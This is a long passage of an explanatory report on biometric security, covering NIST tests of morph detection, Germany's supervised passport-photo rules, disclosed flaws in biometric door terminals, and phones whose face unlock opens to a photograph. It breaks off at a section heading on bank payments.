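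NIST has tested both since 2018 on images that developers have never seen. The miss rate is the share of morphs that the software passes as genuine, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine photographs that it flags. The 2020 figure in the table comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), the 2025 figures from a NIST press release, and the last row from Ngan's May 2026 presentation.

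| Method and conditions | Morphs missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, 2020, most algorithms | over 88% | 1% |
| One photograph, 2025, best case, familiar morphing software | as low as 0% | 1% |
| One photograph, 2025, unfamiliar morphing software | well over 60% | not stated separately |
| Two photographs, 2025, best cases | 10% to 28% | not stated |
| Two photographs, 2026, a leading algorithm | about 28% | 1% |

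Detection has improved since 2020, but the perfect score for single-image detection is misleading because the developer trained the detector on output from the same morphing software used in the test. A passport office has no control over which software a criminal uses. The two-photograph figures are much more useful because they hold up across morphing methods, including ones that NIST keeps secret.

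Missing 28% of morphs would be tolerable in a new safeguard, given that most borders now have no morph detector at all. The false alarms are harder to live with. The number of honest people stopped for each morph caught depends on the prevalence that nobody knows:

share of flags that are morphs = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

where p is the share of photographs that are morphs, d the share of morphs caught and a the false alarm rate. With d at 72% and a at 1%, a million travellers would produce the following results.

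| Assumed prevalence | Morphs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are morphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 9,990 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72 | 9,999 | 1 in 140 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 7 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,390 |

A flag would justify taking a traveller aside in the first case, but in the last, officers would soon learn to ignore flags, as Clear's staff apparently did with theirs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running results page, now reports miss rates at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. Using that rate would cut false alarms to about 3,000 per million but let more morphs through.

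### What NIST advises agencies to do

Under the August 2025 guidance, each agency sets its own threshold by weighing the likely amount of fraud against the staff it has to investigate flags. A passport office might start from its review capacity. If it receives 20,000 applications a day and its examiners can investigate 60, for example, its false alarm rate can be at most 0.3%. For remote enrolment, where a flagged applicant can be sent to a staffed office, Ngan and Grother describe a more sensitive setting that produces more false alarms.

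Morph detection is especially awkward at gates because every false alarm adds to the number of travellers the face matcher already rejects by mistake. One option in the guidance is to loosen the matcher slightly to offset the detector's false alarms, although this may let more ordinary impostors through. This could easily make the gate less secure overall, because people who borrow a lookalike's passport need no morph and may outnumber those who use one. An agency can't know which group is larger until it measures both.

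Ngan has suggested starting more cautiously, by running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. No traveller would be delayed, and the agency would begin to learn how common morphs are. It would have to investigate each flag rather than just count them, because at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the detector in the table would flag 1.007% of photographs, compared with 1.000% if there were no morphs. That difference is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the false alarm rate.

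The guidance also sets out what to do after a photograph is flagged as possibly blended. At a passport office, examiners inspect the photograph, compare it with any earlier ones of the same applicant and search the database for other people who resemble it. If suspicion remains, they refuse the application, keep the evidence and ask for a new photograph taken under trusted conditions. At a border, officers refer the traveller to a second inspection and take a better live picture. They then compare it with the passport photograph to see whether the two match less well than two pictures of one person normally would. Ageing, injury and surgery can also lower the match score, so a low score is not conclusive.

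Human examiners therefore remain important, though they do not detect morphs reliably on their own. Slides from a symposium held by ICAO (2025), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, report that algorithms outperform human observers and that training significantly reduces human errors. Detecting morphs is probably harder in real work than in those experiments. At the 2022 conference, participant Una Kelly pointed out that people might do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the images were morphs. The passport officers in White's Australian study missed some photographs of a different person altogether, and morphs are probably harder to spot because they partly show the right person.

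Neisse argued at a 2024 workshop that error rates which look too high for a detector used alone may be good enough for border guards who also have other risk information, according to Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks*. For example, a suspicious photograph and an unusual route together justify more attention than either alone.

### After printing and scanning

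Most published morph detectors were trained on digital files, but some passport offices still accept paper photographs and scan them. In October 2026, Paulo and colleagues measured how printing and scanning affect detection. They printed and scanned every picture in a standard test set of 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs of six kinds, using one printer and two scanners at two resolutions. They then ran eight detectors, all trained only on digital images, on the original and scanned versions.

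The study reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses morphs at the same rate as it flags genuine photographs. Guessing would give 50%. The average across the eight detectors was 11.00% on digital files. After printing and scanning, it was about 42% with the first scanner and 39% to 40% with the second. Scanning at the higher resolution barely changed the average.

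| Detector | Digital files | After printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight (SelfMAD++) | 1.06% | 7% to 8% |
| Average of the eight | 11.00% | about 42% |
| Worst of the eight (FD-MAD) | 5.10% | 76% to 78% |

FD-MAD, the researchers' own detector, had the second-best digital score. Its equal error rate here was far above 50%, which means it tended to rate genuine photographs as more suspicious than morphs. Two other detectors were also above 50%, and these three raise the average. The median at the higher resolution was about 36%, which is still too high for any practical use.

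Printing and scanning the morphs did not make face recognition less likely to accept them. At an FMR of 0.1%, the four algorithms accepted between 81% and 99.5% of the scanned morphs, compared with 71% to 99% of the digital ones. The researchers suggest that printing and scanning blurs the fine traces that detectors look for but preserves the broader facial structure that face recognition uses.

Paulo and colleagues used a single printer and deliberately did not retrain the detectors on scanned pictures, which other researchers have found to help. An office that buys a detector adapted to its own scanner should get better results. However, the equal error rate is calculated at the threshold that balances the two types of error on scanned pictures, so an office that keeps a threshold chosen for digital files could do worse. The study also had only 204 genuine photographs, too few to measure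 a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would be less than one photograph.

NIST had seen the weakness in a different form in 2020, when most of the algorithms it tested flagged nearly all scanned photographs, including genuine ones. Those false alarms would have swamped an office, but somebody would have noticed the problem. A detector that fails like FD-MAD lets morphs through without raising an alarm, so a buyer needs to test each product on pictures from the actual scanner.

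### Taking the photograph under supervision

An agency can avoid most of this by taking the photograph itself. If an official watches the applicant being photographed and the picture goes straight into the file, nobody can substitute a morph. Ngan and Grother put supervised capture first among the defences. They rate unattended booths and phone applications as less trustworthy, because somebody could show the camera a picture or interfere with the data. Such equipment needs presentation attack detection and protection against tampering.

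Germany has gone further than most countries to prevent blended passport photographs. Its Federal Ministry of the Interior explained in *Häufig gestellte Fragen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit*, a set of questions and answers on the bill, that freely available software could now alter photographs so well that two or more people could travel on one passport. The law dates from December 2020, but the photograph rules took effect only on 1 May 2025. Applicants now have their picture taken either at the office, by a machine for 6 euros, or by a certified photographer, who sends it encrypted to a secure cloud. The office retrieves it with a code that the applicant brings. heise online's *Digital photos only* reported that more than 3,200 photographic businesses had registered before the change and that offices could accept paper prints in exceptional cases until 31 July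 2025.

The state printer, Bundesdruckerei, has installed its capture devices at about 5,500 locations. In August 2025, about half of the pictures came from devices on site and the rest from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud, according to Biometric Update's account of the German programme. The mention of scans suggests that some photographs were still on paper, and a photograph checklist from the German Embassy in Vienna still provides for conventional prints where the rules permit them. Applicants inside Germany can also choose between the office and a photographer.

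The photographers are the part of the scheme that most depends on trust. Encryption protects the picture on its way to the office, but it cannot show whether the photographer sent a morph. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* names untrustworthy providers and mistakes by officials as remaining weaknesses. The institute develops morph detection software, so it has an interest in pointing them out, but it is right that certification does not make every business honest. Still, a dishonest photographer leaves a record, because the picture comes from a registered account, whereas an applicant with a paper print could say that the shop had made a mistake. Supervised capture also does not stop an applicant from enrolling their own face under somebody else's name, which appears to be what happened at Clear.

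Passports issued before the change stay valid until they expire, so a ten-year passport issued with a morphed photograph in April 2025 could work at gates until April 2035. The morph also becomes harder to detect as the passport ages, because the software has to distinguish the effects of morphing from those of ageing. Recalling every older passport would be enormously expensive for a fraud of unknown size, so gates will have to handle these documents for about a decade.

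Foreign passports are a longer-lasting problem. German gates also read passports from countries where applicants still send in their own photographs, and German rules cannot change how those countries issue them. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with supervised capture, which would spare many honest travellers a false alarm. For German passports, at least, gates would also have to check the date of issue and keep running morph detection on those issued before May 2025.

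## Biometric door terminals in workplaces and critical sites

Employers with face or fingerprint door terminals usually enrol their staff in person, so blended photographs are much less of a concern than at border gates, which often rely on a photograph the traveller supplied. But employers also have to protect the database, the network and the lock.

A door terminal is the biometric check closest to safety-critical equipment. It may guard a chemical store, a hospital pharmacy, a laboratory or a data centre, often with no physical screening behind it. A false accept puts the wrong person within reach of the equipment, but the intruder still needs further access or knowledge to operate a valve or shut down a server.

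### From the reader to the lock

*Hands-Free Lockpicking*, by Stockenreitner and Schober of the security firm SEC Consult, describes the parts that most door systems share. A reader beside the door captures a card number, a fingerprint or a face. A controller nearby checks whether that person may enter at that time and, if so, releases the lock. Management software, typically on a central server, holds the user profiles and permissions, and a network connects it to the doors. A face terminal can combine several of these parts in one box, with its own camera, matching software and local database.

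A presentation attack targets the sensor, but faults elsewhere can open the door without deceiving the matching software, and the false match rate (FMR) does not measure them. If an intruder adds their own face to the database, the software will correctly recognise them. If the permissions are wrong, a correctly identified cleaner can walk into the laboratory. A controller that does not check where its commands come from may accept a forged one, and an intruder who takes over the controller can release the lock with nobody at the reader.

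### Twenty-four flaws in one terminal

In June 2024 the cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2024) announced 24 vulnerabilities in a face recognition terminal made by ZKTeco. It said such readers were widely used, at sites from nuclear and chemical plants to hospitals and offices, but did not name any site or count the terminals.

INCIBE's *CVE-2023-3938* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the affected products as ZKTeco's ProFace X, two models sold under the Smartec brand, "and possibly others". Distributors sell the terminal under different names, according to Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal*, so some owners may not know that the warning applies to them.

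One of the flaws could let an attacker authenticate as anyone registered in the terminal. Others could let an attacker copy the stored photographs and other biometric data, add an unauthorised person to the database, or take full control of the device and use it to attack the rest of the company's network. Kaspersky says a stolen photograph could also help in a presentation attack, but only under limited conditions.

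INCIBE's entry rates the flaw that allows authentication as any stored person 4.6 out of 10, or medium severity. This is a base score, which doesn't account for where the device is installed, so the flaw scores the same at a gym as at a nuclear plant. A security team that patches flaws in order of base score could therefore be late to fix an important door.

The timeline in GCVE's *CVE-2023-3943* (2024), a public record of one group of the flaws, begins with their discovery in May 2023. Kaspersky first wrote to the manufacturer, ZKTeco, that September, sent the details in December and had received no response by May 2024. When Kaspersky published its findings, it did not know whether ZKTeco had issued patches. It advised owners to install any available patch, put the terminals on a separate part of the network, replace default passwords and strengthen weak default settings.

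### The exposed BioStar 2 database

The South Korean company Suprema makes BioStar 2, a web-based platform for managing doors and permissions. On 5 August 2019, researchers working for vpnMentor, a website that reviews VPN services, found a BioStar 2 database open to the internet. According to vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019), the researchers could access 27.8 million records, including more than a million fingerprint records, face images, unencrypted passwords and logs of people entering secure areas. They contacted Suprema on 7 August, and the company closed the database on 13 August.

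The 27.8 million records probably covered far fewer people, because each entry and exit can create its own record. Suprema said it had found no sign that anyone had downloaded the data and that the number of potentially affected users was "significantly less" than reported, according to BBC's *Biostar 2*. Biometric Update reported that Suprema's president told customers the incident concerned a limited number of users of one cloud interface, which the vast majority did not use. vpnMentor had suggested that all 1.5 million BioStar 2 installations could be vulnerable and had pointed to the thousands of organisations using AEOS, Nedap's access system. Nedap replied that AEOS connected only to locally installed copies of BioStar 2, not to the cloud version. vpnMentor's wider estimate therefore looks too high, although its researchers did see the records they described.

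vpnMentor said that Suprema had stored people's actual fingerprints, which criminals could copy. Suprema said that the files held templates from which nobody could reconstruct a complete fingerprint or face. According to Bloomberg's *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*, this account conflicted with a statement from the Belgian regulator. The law firm Hunton reported that the regulator was investigating the exposure of about 2,000 fingerprints of employees at the staffing agency Adecco Belgium. vpnMentor proposed storing only a hash of each fingerprint, as websites do with passwords. Ordinary hashing would not work because no two scans of a finger are identical, and a small change in the input produces a completely different hash.

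That dispute matters a great deal for privacy but less for door security, because an intruder with a working administrator password would not need to copy anyone's finger. vpnMentor warned that such a person could create an account with their own fingerprint, replace the print on an existing account, or delete the log entries afterwards. The reader would then accept the intruder's real finger, much as Clear's kiosk apparently accepted the man at Reagan National. vpnMentor did not report that anyone had entered a building this way.

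### Later warnings and one real attack

Attackers have since tried to exploit a biometric company's software to get into a critical site's computer network. The Hacker News (2025), citing an investigation by the security company Fortinet, reported that an Iranian state-sponsored group had spent nearly two years in the network of a critical infrastructure operator in the Middle East. The group first got in with stolen login details. After the operator removed it in late 2024, the group tried to return through known flaws in BioTime, ZKTeco's staff attendance software. Fortinet found no evidence that the group had penetrated the separate network for industrial equipment.

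In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) added one of the BioTime flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A week earlier, ZKTeco (2025) had urged customers to install a corrected version. The build number suggests that ZKTeco fixed the mainstream version in June 2024, six months before the group's attempt, but the notice gives no date for the fix to the separate Middle East version. Later in May 2025, CISA warned in *ZKTeco BioTime multiple vulnerabilities* (2025) that every version had a separate weakness, a default password that some users never change. ZKTeco had not yet fixed it, so CISA advised users to change their passwords.

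SEC Consult examined door systems made by dormakaba, a Swiss company whose customers include energy providers and airport operators. It found more than 20 flaws that could have let attackers unlock doors, obtain PINs or go further into a company's network, according to SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms*. dormakaba said that a few thousand customers were potentially affected, a small number of them with high security requirements, and that an attacker would already need access to the customer's own network or hardware. That is probably true for most customers, but SEC Consult found a few dozen vulnerable systems that were reachable from the internet.

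SEC Consult first contacted dormakaba in April 2024, according to heise online's *Access control systems*, and dormakaba's *Security Advisories* page dates the public notices to 26 January 2026. Stockenreitner and Schober praise how dormakaba handled their report. The long delay gave customers time to update equipment that is slow to replace, but anyone who found the same flaws independently could have exploited them in the meantime.

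In April 2026, CISA's *Anviz Multiple Products* (2026) listed 12 flaws in two devices and an attendance program from Anviz, another maker of biometric terminals. The flaws affected all versions and could give an attacker full control of a device. CISA says the products are used in ten sectors, including energy, healthcare and defence manufacturing. Anviz did not respond to CISA. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26-368)* (2026) relayed the warning to Canadian organisations.

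| Product | Made public | What was wrong | Remedy at the time | Misuse reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suprema BioStar 2, cloud service | August 2019 | Database open to the internet | Closed a day earlier | Suprema found no sign of downloads |
| ZKTeco face terminals | June 2024 | 24 flaws | Unknown to Kaspersky | None in Kaspersky's announcement |
| ZKTeco BioTime | May 2025 (CISA's warnings) | File access flaw and default password | Update for the first; for the second, only advice to change passwords | Attempted return to a company network |
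| dormakaba door systems | January 2026 | More than 20 flaws | Patches and a security guide | dormakaba knew of none |
| Anviz devices and software | April 2026 | 12 flaws | None from the manufacturer | None known to CISA |

The list of products depends as much on whose systems get tested as on who makes weak locks. Large door systems are expensive, and manufacturers rarely sell them through ordinary shops. Stockenreitner and Schober could study dormakaba's system only because SEC Consult had moved and no longer needed the one in its old office. A product may have no published flaws simply because no independent researcher has been able to examine it.

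### Why so few incidents become public

None of these disclosures describes an intruder entering a site because a biometric terminal accepted them, or anyone being hurt as a result. This absence is only weak evidence that such incidents do not happen.

Adecco Belgium notified the data protection authority about BioStar 2 because personal data had been exposed. A stranger who gets through a laboratory door and steals chemicals may expose no personal data, in which case data protection law would not require a report. Some industries, such as nuclear power, have their own rules for reporting security incidents, but regulators keep many details confidential. In other industries, a company that discovers an intruder has good reasons to keep quiet, since publicity would embarrass it and might show others a way in. CISA said it knew of no attacks using the Anviz flaws, but it relies largely on what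 organisations choose to tell it. Dormakaba made a similar statement, and it relies on its customers for this information.

A company may never learn of a false accept, because the log records the impostor as the genuine employee. The error is noticeable only if other evidence contradicts the log, such as a camera recording or the employee's holiday dates. If something goes missing, the log may lead investigators to wrongly suspect that employee.

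These obstacles could keep hundreds of intrusions from becoming public. Suppose, hypothetically, that sites notice one such intrusion in ten, trace one in five of those to the terminal, and make one in 20 of the traced cases public. Only one intrusion in 1,000 would then become public. After 500 intrusions, the chance that none had become public would be about 61% (0.999^500). That chance would fall to 5% after about 3,000 intrusions.

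The lack of public reports is better evidence that intruders have not caused disasters than that intrusions have not happened. If an intruder caused an explosion or a death, investigators would ask how they got in, and the answer would be harder to keep secret. Intrusions through terminals may also be rare, because an intruder can often follow an employee through the door or borrow a card, and neither requires knowledge of the terminal's software.

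### Cards, codes, guards and zones

A site can limit the damage from a false accept by also requiring a card or code. A card helps partly because the terminal then compares the face with only the cardholder's. Suppose a terminal stores the faces of 5,000 employees and has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. A stranger who looks into the camera is compared with all 5,000 and has about a 1 in 200 chance of matching somebody. If the terminal requires a card first, a stranger with a stolen card has to match its owner, and the chance falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The company can also cancel a lost card or change a code, which it cannot do with a face.

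Adding a biometric reader can also make a building less secure. Stockenreitner and Schober point out that companies often mount readers on the public side of the door and connect them directly to the internal network, so someone who tampers with a reader may reach internal systems. They write that the controller should always be on the secured side. Network separation, which Kaspersky recommends, would limit what a compromised reader exposes.

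Dividing a site into zones limits how far an intruder can go after a terminal wrongly accepts them. A typical site has separate permissions for the outer boundary, the building and restricted rooms. An intruder accepted as an office worker should get into the offices but not the server room, and permissions limited to working hours should keep them out at night. A guard can also notice or question a stranger, if the guard does not treat a green light as proof of identity.

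The failure rates of these layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If three doors would each wrongly accept an intruder one time in 100, and the failures are independent, the intruder's chance of passing all three is one in a million. But if all three doors rely on the same database and someone has added the intruder to it with full permissions, all three will open. The most dangerous rooms therefore need at least one check that the main system's administrators cannot change on their own, such as a separately managed lock or a second person who has to approve entry.

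Extra checks also delay authorized staff. If each of three doors wrongly rejects 1% of genuine attempts, about 3% of employees will be stopped at least once on the way in. That may be acceptable outside a chemical store but not on the route to an emergency ward, where a delay can harm patients.

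## Face and fingerprint unlocking on phones

Most smartphones let their owners unlock the screen with a face or fingerprint instead of a code. A false accept exposes one person's messages, photographs and payment cards, and no guard or colleague is there to notice the stranger. The phone compares each face only with the one or two its owner has enrolled, so chance matches are rare. Photographs are a bigger problem, because most models in recent consumer tests unlocked when shown a flat picture of the owner.

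### Apple's figures for a random stranger

Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, part of its security guide, puts the probability that a random person could unlock someone's device at less than 1 in 1,000,000 for face recognition (Face ID) and less than 1 in 50,000 for fingerprint recognition (Touch ID). The probability rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 with two enrolled appearances and 1 in 10,000 with five enrolled fingerprints, because each extra enrolment gives a stranger another chance to match.

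The device requires its passcode after five failed attempts. If the attempts are independent, a stranger who uses all five has a less than 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking a device with one enrolled face, and up to about a 1 in 2,000 chance with five enrolled fingerprints. A thief who tried their own face on 1,000 stolen iPhones would have at most a 0.5% chance of unlocking any of them.

Apple says a false match is more likely for twins and siblings who look like the user, and for children under 13, whose facial features may not have fully developed. The risk for these groups rises further if the user has allowed Face ID to work with a mask. Apple recommends a passcode for anyone concerned about false matches.

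The iPhone X, launched in 2017, was the first phone with Face ID. In an informal test by Business Insider, it repeatedly refused the enrolled user's identical twin brother, as MacRumors (2017) reported. 9to5Mac's *Mother shows how her iPhone X can be unlocked* described a 10-year-old boy who could reliably open his mother's phone. Neither informal test gives a false accept rate, but errors between relatives matter because relatives who resemble the owner often live in the same home and have more chances to try the phone than a random stranger.

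Apple's guide gives no comparable probability for photographs or masks, so the best public evidence on photographs comes from consumer organisations.

### Phones that opened to a photograph

The Dutch Consumentenbond published a test in January 2019 in which a photograph of the owner unlocked 42 of 110 phones. According to Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*, the photograph unlocked phones from Samsung, Huawei, Nokia and Sony, but not those from Apple and OnePlus. Some others, mostly from LG, failed only on looser settings, WeLiveSecurity (2019) reported. The Consumentenbond counted versions of one model with different storage or SIM slots separately, which somewhat inflated the total. Sophos News' *A photo will unlock many Android phones using facial recognition* (2019) noted that the Consumentenbond also gave little detail of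 its method.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, began reporting similar failures in 2023. Its *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* listed 19 of 48 new phones as failing. Most of the 19 were cheap or mid-range, but one had launched at £949.99. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* gives Which?'s latest count, to March 2026. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reported a new count that the Consumentenbond published in July 2026.

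| Organisation and period | Phones tested | Opened to a photograph | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, published January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, from August 2022 to its first report in 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, October 2022 to March 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026, phones still on sale | 133 | 92 | 69% |

The two Which? counts overlap, so they are not separate samples. The failure rate in the Which? tests rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025. Which? tested only about 60 phones a year on average, so the nine-percentage-point drop could easily be chance. The long-term rise is less likely to be chance, since both organisations found it, but it may still partly reflect which models they chose to test, because neither tests a random sample of the market.

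These are also shares of phone models, not of owners. Apple sells few models to many customers, and some Android owners never turn on face unlock, so the share of owners at risk is probably much lower than 64% or 69%.

Neither a high price nor a good past result guarantees secure face unlock. The €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra failed the Dutch test. OnePlus face unlock resisted the photographs in 2019 but failed on several recent phones. Samsung has improved, and its Galaxy S26 series passed the latest Which? tests. Apple and Google were the only makers whose face unlock the Consumentenbond found safe on every device tested.

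### Depth sensors and single cameras

Apple's advantage comes mainly from its hardware. Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to build a depth map, and it also takes an infrared image. The phone converts both into a mathematical representation and compares it with the enrolled one. Printed and digital photographs contain no depth information, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. By default, Face ID also checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone, which makes the phone harder to unlock while its owner is asleep.

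Most Android phones, especially cheaper ones, use the ordinary front camera for face unlock. The camera produces a flat picture of both a real face and a photograph of one, so the presentation attack detection (PAD) software has to distinguish them without depth, the most useful measurement for doing so.

Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also use a single camera, but Speight credits machine learning for their much better security. Good software can therefore stop a flat photograph without a depth sensor, but the protection then depends entirely on software whose quality a buyer cannot judge in a shop. Resisting a flat photograph also does not prove that a phone would resist a mask.

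### Warnings and the makers' replies

The makers mostly replied that face unlock is a convenience and that customers who want security should use something else. Samsung told Which? that its fingerprint reader offered the highest level of authentication. Honor said face unlock was meant for convenience and recommended its "Pro" models, which have depth sensing, for banking. Motorola said it advised customers during setup to use a PIN, password or pattern. In 2026, Nothing and Oppo gave no comment for publication.

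HMD Global, which makes Nokia phones, said its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem, although two of its models had failed in the Which? laboratory. Both accounts may be accurate, since such results vary with the tester, but Which? said it could fool the affected phones "easily and repeatedly".

Most of the phones that failed displayed a warning that face recognition could not be relied on for security, according to STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones*. However, Which? counts a warning as adequate only if the main setup screens explicitly state that a photograph or a lookalike could unlock the phone. Xiaomi met this standard on 26 vulnerable models, while Motorola and OnePlus together sold 27 vulnerable models that did not.

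OnePlus objected that every user has to read a statement before switching on face recognition. The statement warns that an object or a similar-looking person could, in rare cases, fool the camera. The warning is prominent enough, but "rare" is misleading when a laboratory can fool the camera with a photograph of the owner.

The Consumentenbond goes further than Which? and considers a warning insufficient. Its director, Sandra Molenaar, said that phones should have good face recognition or none at all. Banning weak face unlock would protect people who click through warnings, but it would also take a convenient feature away from owners who understand the risk and keep little of value on their phones. The case for a ban depends largely on what a weak face unlock can give access to, which Google partly controls through its rules for Android.

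### Android's three classes

Google lets manufacturers sell phones with weak face unlock but limits what that face unlock can authorise. The Android Compatibility Definition Document, which sets the conditions for Android compatibility, sorts biometric systems into three classes, mainly by spoof acceptance rate. This is the share of attacks with an artefact that the system accepts, and it is close to the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). The table gives the limits as Which? reported them in 2023, and Class 2 covers the rates between those for Classes 1 and 3.

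| Class | Spoofs accepted | Unlock the screen | Sign in to other companies' apps | Google Wallet payments above £45 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | No more than 7% | Yes | If the developer allows it | Yes |
| 2 | Between 7% and 20% | Yes | If the developer allows it | No |
| 1 (convenience) | 20% or more | Yes | No | No |

Google introduced the spoof measure in Android 8.1. Google engineer Vishwath Mohan explained that the usual error rates do not account for an active attacker, according to SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security*. To decide whether a system counts as strong, Google also assesses whether someone who has compromised the operating system could read the raw biometric data or inject false data, according to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*.

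Even the strong class permits an artefact to work 7% of the time. If attempts were independent, such an artefact would open a phone within five attempts about 30% of the time, and one that worked 20% of the time would do so about 67% of the time. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that some specialists wanted a limit closer to 1%, which would lower the five-attempt figure to about 5%.

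Class 3 allows a false acceptance rate of up to 1 in 50,000 for random strangers, according to a figure from Google's documentation that Upstate1618 posted on the forum of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android. That rate equals Apple's figure for Touch ID and is 20 times the one for Face ID. Because it is a minimum standard, a particular phone may do much better.

A phone that can be unlocked with a photograph may still comply with Google's rules, because Class 1 allows for frequent failure. Which? suspected that the phones it had fooled were Class 1, but only HMD confirmed this in 2023. Fairphone later confirmed it for its own devices. Google told Which? that manufacturers alone choose the class and are responsible for meeting its requirements. Payment protection therefore depends on manufacturers classifying their own systems correctly, although Google said in 2023 that it was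 working with the industry on a certification programme.

### Apple's weaker unlock for the iPhone Duo

Apple has now adopted a similar division. Its folding phone, the iPhone Duo, went on sale in October 2026 with a fingerprint reader but no Face ID. In November, a test version of its operating system added face unlock through the ordinary front camera. *iOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reports that the feature can unlock the phone but cannot approve Apple Pay purchases, reveal saved passwords or open locked apps. After 45 minutes of inactivity, the owner has to use a fingerprint or passcode.

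*„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* (alexolma, 2026) quotes a Gizmodo report in which Apple said that the iPhone Duo's face unlock lacked the protections of Face ID and Touch ID but was about as accurate as Touch ID, which has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a false match. Early accounts disagree about whether a photograph can unlock the phone. AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) said that a photograph could not trick it. Three days later, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *博主实测翻车* (2026) reported that a blogger had published a video of a photograph unlocking the phone.

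A single video is weak evidence about unfinished software, and it does not contradict Apple's figure, which concerns strangers using their own faces. Apple's restrictions make sense whichever account is right. Google restricts its own single-camera system less, allowing face unlock on a Pixel to approve purchases (Simons, 2026, *Apple brings camera-based Face ID to iPhone Duo*).

### The Galaxy S10 fingerprint fault

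Restricting weak unlock methods doesn't protect a phone if a method classed as strong fails. In 2019, owners of Samsung's Galaxy S10 discovered by accident that its fingerprint reader could accept unenrolled fingers when certain protective covers were on the screen. Some banks suspended fingerprint logins on the affected phones, and Samsung fixed the fault with a software update.

Confining weak face unlock to the home screen would not have prevented this, because the fault was in fingerprint unlock, which banks trusted. Measuring the false match rate on a bare screen would not have revealed the fault either. The banks' response was a useful second defence, because an app that can quickly stop accepting a phone's fingerprint reader protects customers while the manufacturer prepares a fix.

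### Beyond payments

The restrictions on weak face unlock appear to work well for payments. In 2023, British users could make contactless Google Wallet payments of up to £45 without unlocking the phone, so weak face unlock did not affect them. Larger payments required a Class 3 biometric or another secure method. Samsung Pay required a fingerprint or PIN.

Banks, which may have to refund payments that a customer did not approve, added their own rules. Axworthy reports in *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* that twelve of the banks that answered Which?, including HSBC, Lloyds and Halifax, accepted face recognition only on iPhones. The Co-operative Bank required Class 3 on Android, and Nationwide accepted Class 2 or 3. NatWest used its own liveness checks. Barclays declined to share its rules for different handsets.

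Messages and email usually have no such protection. Many apps keep their users logged in, so whoever unlocks the screen can read private conversations, look through photographs of documents and write to the owner's contacts. The owner may never find out that someone else used the phone. Google Wallet may also show recent purchases and the last four digits of a card, which could help someone answer a bank's security questions.

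Someone who unlocks a phone through a false face match may also be able to reset the passwords of accounts that don't use face recognition. Many online services let customers reset a forgotten password through a link or code sent by email or text message, and an intruder may be able to read both on an unlocked phone. Even a service that requires strong authentication at login can be exposed if the phone's email app opens without any. Banks that ask for further proof before a risky transfer are better protected than shops that rely on email alone.

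An intruder still needs both the phone and a picture of its owner. A street thief may have only the phone, but a partner, housemate or colleague can easily have both. Which? describes what criminals could do after fooling a phone's face unlock but gives no case of this happening, and snooping by someone the owner knows would rarely appear in fraud reports. Time limits offer little protection against such a person. Motorola's phones require a code after a restart or four idle hours, but someone at home can pick up the phone a minute after its owner puts it down.

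Owners can remove much of this risk by requiring a fingerprint to open email and messaging apps, which many Android phones allow. Manufacturers could make this the default at least for email, since it gives access to so many other accounts. This would be slightly less convenient, but only when the owner opens those apps.

Which? advises people with a vulnerable phone to turn off face unlock and use a fingerprint or a PIN of at least six digits. If the phone has a fingerprint reader, a fingerprint is the better choice, because people nearby can watch somebody type a PIN. On an iPhone, a stolen passcode also lets a thief do more than a successful face match does, because changing the passcode settings or erasing the phone always requires the passcode. Apple argues that biometrics make longer passcodes practical because people type them less often. An owner who gives up face unlock and then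 chooses a short PIN to save time could be less secure against anyone who can watch them type it.

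## Payments approved by face, fingerprint or voice

Phone makers can stop a weak face unlock from approving payments, but many payment systems make the comparison elsewhere. Some banking apps accept the phone's result, so the bank learns only that a face or finger matched one enrolled on that device. In other systems, the bank or a service it relies on compares the sample with a reference held centrally. China, India and Vietnam use central comparison on a very large scale. With either design, an impostor who is falsely accepted can move money within minutes, and the log will show that the customer approved the payment. That log entry is often the bank's best argument for making the customer bear the loss.

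### A Beijing customer and her bank

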